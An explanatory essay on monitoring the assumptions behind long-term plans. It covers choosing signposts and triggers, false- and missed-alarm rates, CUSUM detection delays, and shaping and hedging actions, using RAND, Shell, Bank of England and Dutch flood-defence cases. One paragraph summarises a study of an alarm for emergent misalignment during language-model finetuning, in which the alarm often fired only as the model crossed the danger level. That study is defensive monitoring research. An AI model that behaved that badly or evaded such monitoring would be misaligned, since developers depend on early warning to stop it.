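The workshop had much less trouble finding signposts for the world in which other countries had found ways to defeat America's long-range weapons. A rival has to demonstrate a new technology before its forces can use it, and people who buy weapons know roughly how long that takes, so they can estimate from a demonstration when the assumption will fail. These signs are easier to fake than a UN intervention, because a rival could stage a misleading demonstration, but they are far less ambiguous. Dewar and colleagues suggested that intelligence or technology specialists should watch for them, since the officers who write doctrine are poorly placed to do so.

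Even here the signs may come too late. The participants also listed a war in which American long-range weapons proved ineffective. That would be very clear evidence, but the Army would get it on the battlefield, much as anti-tank weapons came as a surprise in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Because the warning could come this late, Dewar and colleagues saw reason to start hedging at once.

The difference between technical and political signposts may be fairly general. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2017) found that Dutch water planners also need to separate the two, because different people have to interpret them and learn from them in different ways.

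Political signposts can work, though. Dewar and colleagues retell the strategist Peter Schwartz's account of a case at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The investment depended on gas prices staying where they had been for nearly ten years. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35 per cent of their gas and oil markets, but better relations could end that agreement and let in cheap Soviet gas. Shell's planners reasoned that the Soviet Union would open up only as part of a major economic reform, so they looked for people who might lead one. They identified Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, among others. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

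This was a good signpost because it was public, was unlikely to be faked, and came long before the 35 per cent limit was in serious doubt. But it was several steps away from the assumption about prices. The reformers had to carry out their reforms, relations with the West had to improve, and the Europeans had to drop their limit. Eight years later, Dewar and colleagues could say only that the limit looked likely to fall. They allow for signposts that the monitor starts watching only after an earlier one has occurred, which would suit a chain like this. People retell the case because it worked. Schwartz gave no details of what Shell did in response, and Dewar and colleagues presumed that Shell took the actions it had prepared.

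Planners can also trace causes back further than their plan requires. Dewar and colleagues imagine a world in which the Army spends most of its time cleaning up environmental disasters, including a nuclear accident. A nuclear engineer would want to watch for signs of the accident. Army planners have little use for those signs, because they only need to know that such an accident is plausible and might require the Army's help.

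### Causes move early and results convince

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) sorts signposts for the Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan against flooding and water shortages, by where they lie between cause and result. It distinguishes environment signposts, which track outside conditions such as the sea level, from performance signposts, which track how well the plan is meeting its objectives, for example by measuring flood damage.

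Environment signposts usually change earlier because they are closer to the cause. Their trends are also often easier to see, because fewer other things affect them. Flood damage, a performance signpost, depends on the sea, but also on the year's storms, the condition of the dikes and how much people have built behind them. Performance signposts tend to be more convincing, because they measure the results that the authorities are responsible for. In the invented town, the area of irrigated farmland upstream might grow for years before the river fell noticeably, but a map of farms might not persuade the council to order an expensive plant. An empty reservoir would persuade almost all councillors, but by then it would be too late to start building.

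Haasnoot and colleagues recommend monitoring both the quantity a plan depends on and a related one that is likely to show change sooner. The Dutch plan depends on the sea level along the Dutch coast, but the people monitoring it also track the global average, where a trend should appear sooner. For the barriers that protect the Rotterdam area from storm surges, they count both how often the barriers close and how often an alarm for closing them goes off. Alarms are more frequent, so a change in their number is likely to show earlier. The same approach would work for rare failures that have more frequent near misses.

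A third kind of signpost tracks unintended effects of the plan on society, the economy or the environment. Suppose the town persuades the upstream farms to take less water from the river, and the farmers drill wells instead. The wells might still lower the river, and the gauge would eventually show the drop but not its cause. To catch the problem early, the town would have to monitor the groundwater as well.

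### Criteria that conflict

Haasnoot and colleagues evaluate a signpost and its trigger by five criteria. Both should be measurable, and timely enough to allow a response to be prepared and carried out. They should be reliable, which means seldom producing false or missed alarms, and convincing to the people who have to act. They should also have "institutional connectivity", meaning that they fit the way the responsible organisations make decisions. Haasnoot and colleagues also want people with an interest in the plan to have a say in choosing the signposts, so that they accept the process as fair.

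A signpost can rarely do well on all of these criteria. More years of data make a reading more reliable but leave less time to respond. The most convincing measurements often concern extreme events, which are too rare to reveal a trend in time. Dutch planners, for example, care most about extreme river floods, but Haasnoot and colleagues suggest that average flow can be used instead, because a change in it may be an earlier sign that extremes are becoming more frequent. Officials will then act on the reading only if they accept an argument about how average and extreme flows are related.

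Raso and colleagues measure the value of a single signpost by its informativeness, which is its relevance multiplied by its observability. Relevance is how closely the quantity behind the signpost follows the uncertainty that matters to the plan. Observability is how well planners can determine that quantity from their data. Because the two are multiplied, a signpost that scores close to zero on either is nearly useless. For example, the size of the 100-year flood is perfectly relevant to a city's plan for surviving such a flood, but the city would need an extremely long record to measure a change in it.

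Observability also involves a trade-off between accuracy (freedom from systematic error) and precision (freedom from random error). The town's river varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 20 units. A five-year average has a typical random error of about 9 units, nearly as large as the 10-unit gap between a safe river at 100 and a failing one at 90. A 20-year average halves this error to about 4.5 units. But if the river has been falling by half a unit a year throughout, the 20-year average will be nearly 5 units above the river's current level, compared with 1 unit for the five-year average.

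Raso and colleagues tested two signposts on the Niger River at Niamey, the capital of Niger. They imagined that in 1985 the city had adopted a plan that assumed the river's flood pattern would stay the same. The levees could hold 2,000 cubic metres per second, and the city would raise them if the risk exceeded about one flood in 25 years. The signposts were the average of the yearly peak flows over the past 15 years and the highest peak in the past 25.

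They modelled the yearly peaks with the Gumbel distribution, a standard formula for extreme values, which has one parameter for the typical size of floods and another for their spread. If the typical size rises by 100 units, both signposts, the average peak and the highest of 25 peaks, rise by 100 on average. If the spread parameter rises by 100, the average peak rises by only about 58, while the highest rises by about 380. A city that watched only the average could therefore miss that a river's floods were becoming more erratic. However, the random error in the highest peak is nearly four times as large.

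When Raso and colleagues applied the signposts to the record up to 2013, the average started rising in 1997, but the highest peak did not start rising until 2010. Both had passed their triggers by 2012. They suggest treating the average as an early warning and the highest peak as confirmation. This is sensible, but the test covers one river during a period when its floods did get worse, so it provides little evidence about how often either signpost would give a false alarm.

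A set of signposts should also be complete, covering every uncertainty that could defeat the plan, and parsimonious, using as few signposts as possible. Raso and colleagues reconcile these aims by considering how the planners would respond. A drier climate and new farms would both lower the town's river, and if the town's only response were to build a desalination plant, one river gauge would cover both. If the town might also negotiate with the farms, it would need a second signpost to tell which cause was at work. Sometimes two signposts are informative only in combination. For example, the town runs short only if both its river and its contract with the neighbour fail, so it needs to consider the signposts for the two together.

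Haasnoot and colleagues favor several signposts, because agreement among them makes a warning more convincing. Raso and colleagues warn that signposts which depend on each other give an "illusory sense of confirmation". Haasnoot and colleagues also call for a correction where signposts are correlated, so the two groups differ mostly in emphasis. In practice the correction is easy to forget, because five gauges on one river look like five independent pieces of evidence.

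### The Bank of England's 7 per cent threshold

In August 2013 the Bank of England announced that it did not intend to raise its main interest rate, then 0.5 per cent, at least until unemployment had fallen from 7.8 to 7 per cent. The Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains at length why it chose unemployment, so the case is a good test of how much careful selection of a signpost can achieve.

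Keeping interest rates low depended on the assumption that the economy had enough spare capacity to grow without pushing up inflation. The most relevant measure was the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce. But nobody can observe the output gap, and weak productivity since the financial crisis had made it unusually hard to estimate.

The Bank compared the alternatives on four criteria: how central each was to the working of monetary policy, how likely it was to mislead, how good the data were, and how easily the public would understand it. Economic growth was familiar to the public, but statisticians kept revising the figures. Since 1993, the first estimates had shown annual growth rising above 3 per cent on four occasions, two of which disappeared within six months. The latest figures showed five, none of which had appeared in the first estimates.

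Unemployment was a much better signpost. The figures came out every month with a delay of about six weeks, were seldom revised much and moved smoothly. Their margin of error was about 0.3 percentage points, which mattered because the threshold was only 0.8 points away. Bank staff estimated that unemployment could fall to about 6.5 per cent before it began to add to wage pressure. The Bank wanted to reconsider its policy before then, so it set the threshold at 7 per cent.

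In the vocabulary of assumption-based planning, 7 per cent was a trigger for a review. The Bank called it a "threshold" and kept the word "trigger" for a value that would make it raise rates immediately. It rejected that option because no single indicator could adequately summarise the economy. It also named three "knockouts", any of which would cancel the guidance: a forecast of inflation at 2.5 per cent or more in 18 to 24 months' time, a loss of public confidence that inflation would stay near its 2 per cent target, and a serious threat to financial stability. These served as signposts for the policy's unintended effects. The Bank included outside measures of expected inflation partly because its own forecast depended on its estimate of spare capacity, so an error in the estimate would carry over to the forecast.

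The Bank also warned that the unemployment rate could be misleading. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the rate can fall without anyone finding a job. Britain had 50.8 million people aged 16 or over, and 63.4 per cent of them were working or looking for work. If about 280,000 had stopped looking, that share would have fallen to 62.9 per cent and unemployment would have reached 7 per cent with no rise in employment.

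The threshold seemed a long way off. In its August inflation report, the Bank of England (2013) considered growth still too slow to use up much of the spare capacity. Press reports suggested a wait of about three years (City A.M., *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*). But unemployment fell so quickly that the Bank had to revise its guidance in February 2014 (Economics Online, *Forward guidance*), and the rate dropped below 7 per cent that spring. It fell because employers hired far more workers than the Bank expected while productivity stayed weak, not because large numbers of people gave up looking for work.

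In 2013 the Bank of England expected that a rapid fall in unemployment would mean spare capacity was running out. When the fall came, the Bank judged that the economy still had spare capacity and left interest rates alone. It next changed rates in August 2016, when it cut them after the vote to leave the European Union. The unemployment figures had remained timely, accurate and easy to understand, but they had become less relevant because 7 per cent unemployment, the level the Bank had chosen to watch for, no longer indicated that spare capacity was running out.

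The decision to make 7 per cent a point for review turned out well, since an automatic rule would have raised rates in 2014 against the Bank's own judgement. The drawback, which the Bank had recognised beforehand, was that the public can rely less on a promise to reconsider than on a promise to act. The guidance was meant partly to reduce uncertainty about future interest rates, but the Bank had to replace the 7 per cent figure after six months.

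Planners who use a signpost thus assume that its reading will keep the same connection to the thing they care about, and they can monitor that assumption too. In 2013 the Bank compared unemployment with four other measures of labour-market slack, including hours worked and job vacancies, and found that they all indicated a similar amount. It could have agreed in advance to review the 7 per cent figure if these measures diverged, even if unemployment was still well above that level.

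## Setting triggers that leave time to act

After choosing a signpost, planners have to choose a trigger, the reading at which someone must act. If the council of the invented town sets its trigger close to the river's present average of 100 units a year, it may pay for a desalination plant it does not need. If it sets the trigger close to the tipping point of 90, it may order the plant too late, because construction takes six years.

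### The two error rates

Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, judge a trigger by the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and the chance of a missed alarm when conditions have reached the tipping point. If S is the signpost's reading, T is the trigger and a low reading means danger, as with the river, the two rates are:

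false-alarm rate = P(S ≤ T, given present conditions)

missed-alarm rate = P(S > T, given conditions at the tipping point)

For a signpost that rises with the danger, such as sea level, the inequalities are reversed. Statisticians call the rate of false alarms the significance level of a test, and one minus the rate of missed warnings its power.

Suppose the town watches the average flow over the past ten years and sets the trigger at 95. A single year's flow has a standard deviation of 20 units, so the standard deviation of a ten-year average is 20/√10, or about 6.3. If the river still averages 100, the trigger is 5 units, or 0.79 standard deviations, below the true average. Assuming a normal distribution, the false-alarm rate is about 21 per cent. If the river has averaged 90 for the whole ten years, the trigger is 0.79 standard deviations above the true average, so the missed-alarm rate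 is also about 21 per cent. Both rates are lower than if the council reacted to any single year below 90, which would give 31 per cent false alarms and 50 per cent missed alarms.

Moving the trigger lowers one error and raises the other. At 92 the town would have false alarms 10 per cent of the time and missed alarms 38 per cent of the time, and at 98 the figures would be reversed. To lower both, the town needs a less variable flow or more years of data. If the yearly standard deviation were 10 instead of 20, a trigger at 95 would give error rates of about 6 per cent each. At the actual standard deviation of 20, the town would need to average about 43 years of flow to get both errors down to 5 per cent, but its plan covers only 20 years.

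These rates apply to a single reading, and each further reading gives the council another chance of a false alarm. The ten-year averages at the end of year 10 and year 20 have no years in common, so the chance of a false alarm in at least one of them is 1 − 0.79², or about 38 per cent. Checking every year in between raises that chance further.

### What each error costs

Raso and colleagues also multiply each error rate by the cost of that error and add the results. If an unnecessary plant would waste 100 million and a missed alarm would cost the town 200 million, the total is lowest with a trigger of about 98. Because a missed alarm costs more, the town should accept more false alarms to make a missed one less likely.

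Adding the costs in this way treats the two situations as equally likely. If the council thought there was only a 20 per cent chance of the river falling to 90, the trigger with the lowest expected cost would be about 92. Raso and colleagues understandably leave such probabilities out, because planners under deep uncertainty rarely know them. As a result, the lowest point on their cost curve may not be the best choice on average.

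They consider the choice of a signpost mostly technical and the choice of a trigger partly political, because acting unnecessarily and acting too late can harm different people. In the town, ratepayers would pay for an unnecessary plant, while farmers and households would suffer most from a shortage. The engineers can calculate the error rates for every possible trigger, but the council has good reason to make the choice itself.

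### A dam with two ways to become unsafe

Raso and colleagues tried their method on the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam that separates Lake IJssel in the Netherlands from the Wadden Sea. The dam was due for renovation because it fell short of Dutch standards, which require protection against all but a 1-in-10,000-year event. Under the plan they examined, the authorities would reconsider the renovated dam around 2050. If its risk of failure had risen to 1 in 5,000 years, they would raise the crest. If the risk had dropped to 1 in 12,000 years, they would remove part of the outer core and make the dam more natural and more attractive to visitors.

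The risk could rise because the sea rose faster or because storms pushed the water higher. The researchers used a model of waves overtopping the dam to find how large each change would have to be, by itself, to bring the risk to the 1-in-5,000 level. They then calculated the values two signposts would have at those points.

The first signpost was the average rate of sea-level rise over ten years at Den Oever, the nearest gauge. Planners could use it to tell faster sea-level rise from present conditions with very little error, but its readings were almost the same whether or not storms had become stronger. Planners who watched only this signpost could trust their monitoring and still get no warning of stronger storms.

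The second signpost, the highest water level of each year averaged over 20 years, rises in both cases. Raso and colleagues found a range of triggers that kept both error rates low whichever change occurred. They put the cost of raising the dam unnecessarily at 380 million euros and the cost of a missed alarm at 320 million, the value of the extra flood risk when the chance of failure doubles. The total cost was lowest with a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres, depending on which change was under way.

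The same signpost did not work for the opposite decision, which depended on whether the risk had fallen to 1 in 12,000. No trigger kept both errors low, probably because this change is much smaller. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 doubles the risk, while going to 1 in 12,000 lowers it by only a sixth. Planners therefore have to test a signpost separately for each decision that depends on it.

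Raso and colleagues then added data from four neighbouring gauges, adjusted to conditions at the dam. The errors shrank but did not become negligible. The improvement is probably overstated, because they treated the five gauges as independent, which would reduce the random error by 55 per cent. But a storm is likely to raise the water at all five. If the correlation between any two gauges were 0.8, using five would reduce the error by only about 8 per cent.

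### How long a change takes to detect

The missed-alarm rates for the dam assume that conditions change slowly enough for the 20-year average to match the current state. Soon after a sudden change, most years in the average would still predate it. Planners who need time to act therefore also need to consider how long a change would go unnoticed.

One way to answer this is with the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and which factories use to notice when a production process drifts. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, explains that the test keeps a running total of evidence instead of judging each reading separately. To detect a fall from 100 to 90, the town would use the midpoint, 95, as its reference:

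new total = old total + 95 − this year's flow, or zero if the result is negative

If the first four years bring flows of 97, 78, 110 and 82, the totals are 0, 17, 2 and 15. While the river averages 100, the total tends to lose 5 units a year and stays near zero. If the average falls to 90, the total tends to gain 5 units a year. The monitor raises the alarm when the total passes a fixed limit. A higher limit reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect a real decline.

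Suppose the council will accept one false alarm a century on average. The table in Bourazas puts the limit for this test at 4.418 standard deviations, which for the river is about 88 units. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give a formula by the statistician David Siegmund for the average wait:

average wait = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

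Here b is the limit in standard deviations plus 1.166, and Δ is the size of the fall minus the distance from the present average to the reference, also in standard deviations. The fall is 10 units (0.5 standard deviations), and the reference is 5 units (0.25 standard deviations) below the present average, so Δ is 0.25. Since b is 5.584, 2Δb is 2.792. The average wait is (0.061 + 2.792 − 1) / 0.125, or 14.8 years.

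Two checks support the result. With no fall, Δ is −0.25 and the same formula gives 100 years, the false-alarm interval the council asked for. SAS, a statistical software company, publishes waits computed by another method. For a fall of this size, they are 13.3 years with a limit of 4 standard deviations and 20.9 years with a limit of 6. Interpolating between them gives 14.9 years for the town's limit.

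If the yearly standard deviation were 10, the same fall would be a full standard deviation. The limit for one false alarm a century would be 2.849 standard deviations, Δ would be 0.5 and b would be 4.015. The average wait would then be (0.018 + 4.015 − 1) / 0.5, or 6.1 years, and the SAS table again agrees. The council could also choose a different false-alarm rate:

| Average time between false alarms | Average wait, standard deviation 20 | Average wait, standard deviation 10 |
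|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 11 years | 5 years |
| 100 years | 15 years | 6 years |
| 200 years | 19 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 years | 31 years | 10 years |

The plant takes another six years to build. With a trigger that gives one false alarm a century, the town would therefore be short of water for about 21 years on average after a sudden fall, or 12 years if the noise were halved. The shortage could last longer than average.

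If the town reacted to single dry years and wanted the same false-alarm rate, it would have to set its trigger at about 53 units and would wait nearly 30 years on average for a warning. The running total halves that wait, and a more sophisticated rule would not shorten it much further. Bourazas cites a 1986 proof by George Moustakides that no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects a shift of a given size faster on average. To get an earlier warning, the town must accept more false alarms or find less noisy data.

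The calculation also assumes that each year's flow is independent of the last, but dry years often come in runs. In an example from Bourazas, a test designed to give one false alarm in 200 readings gives one in 38 when the correlation between successive readings is 0.5. The usual remedy is to model the correlation and apply the test to the differences between the readings and the model's predictions.

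Detection can take far longer than 15 years in practice. Keizer, Le Bars and colleagues (2023), in *The acceleration of sea-level rise along the coast of the Netherlands*, found that the sea off the Dutch coast began to rise faster in the 1960s. The rate increased from about 1.5 millimetres a year in 1940–1959 to 2.9 in 2000–2019. Six gauges had recorded the sea level almost without gaps since 1890, yet many earlier studies of the North Sea found no significant acceleration. Shifts in the wind and an 18.6-year tidal cycle had masked it, and Keizer and colleagues detected it by estimating and removing those effects.

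The town could try something similar by correcting each year's flow for rainfall. This would reduce the noise, but if the climate was becoming drier, it would also remove part of the decline the town wanted to detect. The town could instead look only for large changes, which are much easier to see. Raso and colleagues mention 10 millimetres a year as a possible trigger for the dam, more than three times the recent rate.

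### Counting back from the tipping point

Haasnoot and colleagues find the latest moment for a decision by subtracting the next action's lead time from the date of the tipping point. A town whose river will average 90 in year 12 thus has until year 6 to order its plant, and it needs the warning earlier if the council wants time to debate. The lead time can depend on earlier choices, because engineers may be able to build on existing works or may have to remove them first.

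If the average falls steadily from 100 to 90 over those 12 years, it will reach 95 in year 6. The running total uses 95 as its reference, so on average it will start to grow only then, when the decision is due. The town could choose a reference closer to 100 to detect a smaller fall, but smaller falls take longer to distinguish from chance variation.

One response is to require less certainty for cheaper steps. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading a signal by the probability of getting such a reading if nothing had changed. A signal is strong if that probability is below 5 per cent, moderate if it is between 5 and 15 per cent, and weak if it is between 15 and 25 per cent. The town would get a weak signal when its ten-year average fell to about 95.7 units, a moderate one at 93.4 and a strong one at 89.6. The strong signal would therefore come only when the average was already below the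 tipping point.

Haasnoot and colleagues consider a weak signal enough to justify research and preparation. They would normally want a strong signal before a large investment such as a flood defence. But if the works take 20 to 30 years and being late could cause severe harm, they would allow a decision on a weak signal, especially if projections pointed the same way.

They also used simulated records to estimate when Dutch signposts would give a signal. In a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100, half of the simulated records of yearly rainfall shortage showed a trend significant at the 5 per cent level by a date between 2025 and 2035. Average summer river flow took about ten years longer. Whether these signals would come early enough depends on when the tipping point is reached and how long the response takes.

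Planners can also define an early signal and a later trigger in advance. Researchers in New Zealand did this for coastal flooding by counting smaller floods to get warning of larger ones. They wanted to avoid a situation in which a sea level that now has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year occurs five times in ten years. Their trigger for changing course was five occurrences in ten years of a lower level, which now has a 5 per cent yearly chance, and their early signal was five occurrences of a still lower level, with an 18 per cent yearly chance.

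Chance alone would rarely set off either warning. If the sea were not rising and the years were independent, about 2 per cent of decades would have five or more years reaching the 18 per cent level, and fewer than one in 10,000 would have five or more reaching the 5 per cent level. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast the sea will rise and when the storms will come.

Across six sites and three sea-level scenarios, the median start of the ten-year period was 2030 for the early signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the unacceptable flooding. The 11 years between the last two dates overstate the time available, because the trigger is met only at the fifth flood, which might not come until 2053. The researchers were 80 per cent confident that the early signal would come before the unacceptable flooding, but only 50 per cent confident that the trigger would. A more cautious trigger could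 easily fire decades too soon. The researchers therefore recommended adding social and economic signals, such as insurers withdrawing cover.

Their levels did not work everywhere. In Zanzibar, where tides account for most of the variation in sea level, a small rise greatly increases the number of floods, and the New Zealand signal was already occurring. At Galveston, Texas, where storm surges matter more, the warnings came later and overlapped more with the flooding they were meant to precede.

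### RAND's warning-time questions

In 1993 Dewar and colleagues had already proposed a way to decide which actions can wait for a warning. Planners ask how soon the assumption could fail, how well they could foresee the failure, and how long the action would take to have its effect. They then follow a short procedure:

1. Will there be a warning that the assumption is failing? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
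2. Will the warning come early enough for the action to take effect? If so, wait for it. If not, consider acting in the near term.
3. Could the organisation still act quickly enough to benefit after the assumption has failed? If so, wait. If not, consider acting in the near term.

For the Army, the near term began about two years ahead, since planners could not change the budget before then.

In the town, a ban on watering gardens can wait, because the council could impose one within weeks of a shortage. The plant can't wait, because the gauge's warning would probably come less than six years before the town needed the water. The answer to question 2 is therefore no.

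The procedure has two weaknesses. It does not directly use the planners' first answer, how soon the assumption could fail. If the river could not fall to 90 before year 15, the council could put off the plant until year 9 even without a gauge. The procedure also considers whether a warning comes but not when, though the town's warning might come in year 3 or year 30. Planners could improve question 2 by asking how likely the warning is to come in time, at a false-alarm rate the organisation can accept.

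An alarm can produce few false positives and still give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes an alarm for use while a language model is trained further on a narrow set of examples, which can make the model behave badly more generally. Only 2 per cent of the alarm's readings were false positives. In 24 runs, the model crossed the danger level and the alarm went off. The alarm came before the crossing in four of these runs, at the same point in 16 and after it in four, so the median lead time was zero. That may be acceptable for developers who can immediately stop the run and return to an earlier saved version of the model, but not for a town that needs six years to respond.

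### When no trigger is good enough

Sometimes planners can find an earlier signpost. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) reviews one for abrupt changes in the climate, such as the collapse of an ocean current. As some systems approach an abrupt change, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement becomes more similar to the one before. A monitor can track that similarity without a detailed model of the system. But the method assumes that outside pressure builds slowly and steadily, that the noise is simple and that there are plenty of good data. If any of these assumptions fails, the method can both raise false alarms and miss real changes, and analysts often have no clear way to check the assumptions.

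Du Plessis and colleagues also point out that some actions need no warning. An organisation should take any action that costs nothing and would help if the change came. Most useful actions cost something, so planners have to compare the cost of acting without a warning with the cost of waiting for one.

Suppose the plant costs the town 100 million and each year of shortage costs 10 million. If the council waits for the running total and the river suddenly falls to 90, the town can expect 15 years of shortage before the alarm and six more during construction. Those shortages would cost 210 million. If it builds now and the river never falls, it wastes 100 million. Ignoring interest and false alarms, and assuming the plant would open before the river fell, building now is cheaper on average if the chance of a fall, p, is above about 32 per cent (210p > 100(1 − p)).

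With half the noise, the shortage would last about 12 years and the cut-off would rise to 45 per cent, so waiting would make sense in more cases. Reducing construction from six years to one would raise the cut-off only to 38 per cent, because most of the delay comes from detecting the fall. The council may find it easier to judge whether the chance of a fall is above or below a third than to estimate it precisely.

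When no trigger keeps the costs of both errors low, Raso and colleagues recommend looking for better signposts first. If there are none, or they cost more than they are worth, they recommend including "static robust actions", which work acceptably across the whole range of futures, so planners don't have to detect which one has arrived. Haasnoot and colleagues also accept that waiting for a signal can be too risky for flood defences with long lead times.

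For the town, a static robust plan might combine repairs to leaking pipes with enough recycled water to manage on any average river flow between 80 and 100 units. This would cost more than the original plan if the flow stayed at 100, but the town's water supply would no longer depend on the council noticing a drop in flow in time.

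## Actions that protect an assumption and actions that prepare for its failure

When a warning would come too late, planners have to act before they know whether an assumption will fail. They can take shaping actions, which change the chance of failure, or hedging actions, which change how much harm a failure would do. Dewar and colleagues count a step as shaping or hedging only if the organisation takes it in the current planning cycle.

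### Telling shaping from hedging

Dewar and colleagues give the example of a picnic that rain might spoil. Before any rain falls, the hosts can clear a space indoors for the table, decide who will carry what, and move the barbecue under the eaves. These actions are hedging because they prepare for rain without making it less likely. Carrying the table indoors once it starts raining is not hedging, because the hosts don't have to do it beforehand. In Dewar's example of an unreliable car, the hedge is asking the neighbour today whether their car will be free on Friday, and driving it on Friday is the response that the hedge makes possible.

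The wording of an assumption determines whether an action is a hedge or a shaping action. Moving the barbecue is a hedge if the hosts' assumption is "It will not rain", but it is a shaping action if their assumption is "We will be able to cook outside", because it makes it more likely that they can cook. Similarly, someone who assumes "I will get to dinner on time" can shape that assumption by repairing the car or by arranging to borrow another. Planners therefore need to write an assumption down before they sort the actions. It helps to keep the wording narrow, since almost any sensible action will count as shaping if the assumption is that everything will turn out well.

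One of RAND's examples is doubtful for this reason. Planners at Shell were testing the assumption that oil prices would stay high, and the company began research on a cleaner, high-performance petrol that it could sell for more. Dewar and colleagues call this a shaping action, but better petrol would not keep oil prices high. It would help Shell earn more than its rivals after prices had collapsed, so it was a hedge against the failure of that assumption. It was a shaping action only for the narrower assumption that Shell's petrol would fetch a good price.

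Some later planners use "hedging" more narrowly than RAND, whose term covers actions against both likely and uncertain harms. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a scheme in which hedging actions deal only with uncertain harms, and actions against likely harms are called "mitigating".

### Wanting an assumption to fail

Planners have to decide whether they want an assumption to hold or fail before they try to shape it, but they can prepare a hedge against its failure without making that decision. Dewar and colleagues observe that organisations usually dislike any threat to their assumptions and rarely work out what would happen if those assumptions failed.

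Planners would sometimes be better off if an assumption failed. Suppose that officers defending a position have assumed the enemy will take one route, but then find a way to inflict far heavier losses on a second route. They would now prefer the enemy to take the second route, so they try to make it look attractive. If they succeed, they will have made the assumption in their original plan false.

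At the Army 21 workshop, each group had to agree on whether the Army should want the world it had imagined. Dewar and colleagues were surprised that agreement did not always come easily. Nobody wanted the world in which America's long-range weapons no longer worked, and it was fairly obvious that the most important shaping action was to spend enough on research to defeat any enemy countermeasures to precision guidance and stealth. But the participants thought the world in which the Army had lost its main role in keeping the peace abroad was better than their own. They looked for ways to bring it about, which was difficult because the Army controlled very little of what would cause it.

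### Finding hedges in an imagined world

Planners imagine that an assumption has failed, make a new plan for that future, and then keep only the actions the organisation must take today to be able to use that plan later.

In the Army's scenario, pressure on the federal budget, weaker industry and the rise of the United Nations slowly end American dominance. The United Nations still calls on the US Navy and Air Force, but it uses regional armies for operations on land. The US Army therefore has little to do overseas and gets less funding.

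The participants designed a three-part Army for this world. A combat force of three to five divisions could still fight abroad. A large body of reservists would work on domestic assistance and training, and some full-time soldiers would train the National Guard and the reserves. Officers would rotate among all three parts. The new Army's tasks might include combating drugs, policing the border and running a national training and education service. The participants then worked out how to change the existing Army into the new one and which steps to take immediately.

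Most of such a redesign can wait, and disbanding divisions while the Army still had its old role would be reckless. But a trial rotation of a few officers through domestic work would be a plausible hedge, because it would take few resources and the Army would need years to produce senior commanders with that experience.

An imagined world needs only enough detail to make the failure vivid, and the right details depend on who is planning. If America's long-range weapons stopped working, engineers trying to restore them would need to know how the enemy had defeated the weapons, while officers who write doctrine would need to know what kind of battle the Army could no longer fight. Dewar and colleagues suggest three to six worlds for most purposes, based on experience in business. They strongly recommend the technique but acknowledge that their reasons come more from experience than from logic.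 A small group of leaders could also discuss the failed assumption without inventing a world around it.

Shell found several hedges this way. Its planners imagined the arrival of cheap Soviet gas and a collapse in the unity of the oil-exporting countries. Shell then made an extra effort to reduce the cost of the Troll platform. This lowered the gas price at which the platform would still make money, though it did not affect the price of gas itself.

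Shell also avoided investing too much in new oil fields and did not join its competitors in buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. These hedges cost little to carry out because they consisted of not doing something, but if prices had kept rising, Shell would have missed the profits its competitors made.

Another hedge is to start early on work that takes a long time. Shell's planners questioned the assumption that oil prices would settle down, and imagined a future in which traders bought and sold oil like any other commodity. A company with a trading system could make money in that market, but such systems generally take years to design. Shell started early, and its system was running by the time the price collapsed.

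### What a hedge is worth

The invented town that depends on a river can shorten its lead time too. Suppose that buying the site and obtaining the permits now costs 5 million and cuts the desalination plant's building time from six years to three. Suppose also that each year of shortage costs 20 million, twice the figure used earlier for this town. If the river fails, the hedge saves three years of shortage, or 60 million. With p as the chance of failure, the hedge pays on average if:

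60p > 5, so p > 5/60, or about 8 per cent

At 10 million for each year of shortage, the cut-off would be about 17 per cent.

This calculation leaves out several things. If the river fails, the town would have to buy the site eventually anyway, so the 5 million is wasted only if the river holds. Counting this lowers the cut-off only slightly, from 8.3 to 7.7 per cent. Resale matters more. If the town could get 3 million back when the river held, it would risk only 2 million, and the cut-off would fall to about 3 per cent.

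Delay makes the hedge less worthwhile, because the town pays now and the savings may come much later. At 4 per cent interest, 60 million saved 15 years from now is worth about 33 million today, which raises the cut-off to 15 per cent.

The calculation is also based on the council ordering the plant no more than three years before the shortage would begin. With five years' warning, the hedge would prevent only one year of shortage and the cut-off would be 25 per cent. With six years' warning, the hedge would prevent no shortage, although the council could still use the three years it had gained to collect more evidence before ordering.

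However, the site would also be useful if the town needed a plant for another reason, such as population growth. The council should therefore compare the cut-off with the chance of needing the plant for any reason, which is higher than the chance of the river failing.

Sydney considered a similar hedge in 2006. The Institute for Sustainable Futures at the University of Technology, Sydney, reviewed the city's water plan for the state government and found that rain-fed supplies and measures to limit demand could meet the city's needs in 2015. The city could protect itself against a severe drought by being ready to use groundwater and desalination. The government had put a desalination plant on hold after protests, but said it would build the plant if the dams fell below 30 per cent.

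According to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Drop desalination plan* (2006), a parliamentary inquiry then recommended removing the project's status as critical infrastructure because better recycling would make the plant unnecessary. A town's permits could meet similar opposition, and the town would lose much of what it had paid for if a later council gave them up. Sydney eventually built a plant. Its operator, Sydney Desalination Plant, has since investigated the site and drawn up conceptual designs for an expansion, so that it can move quickly if the government asks for one.

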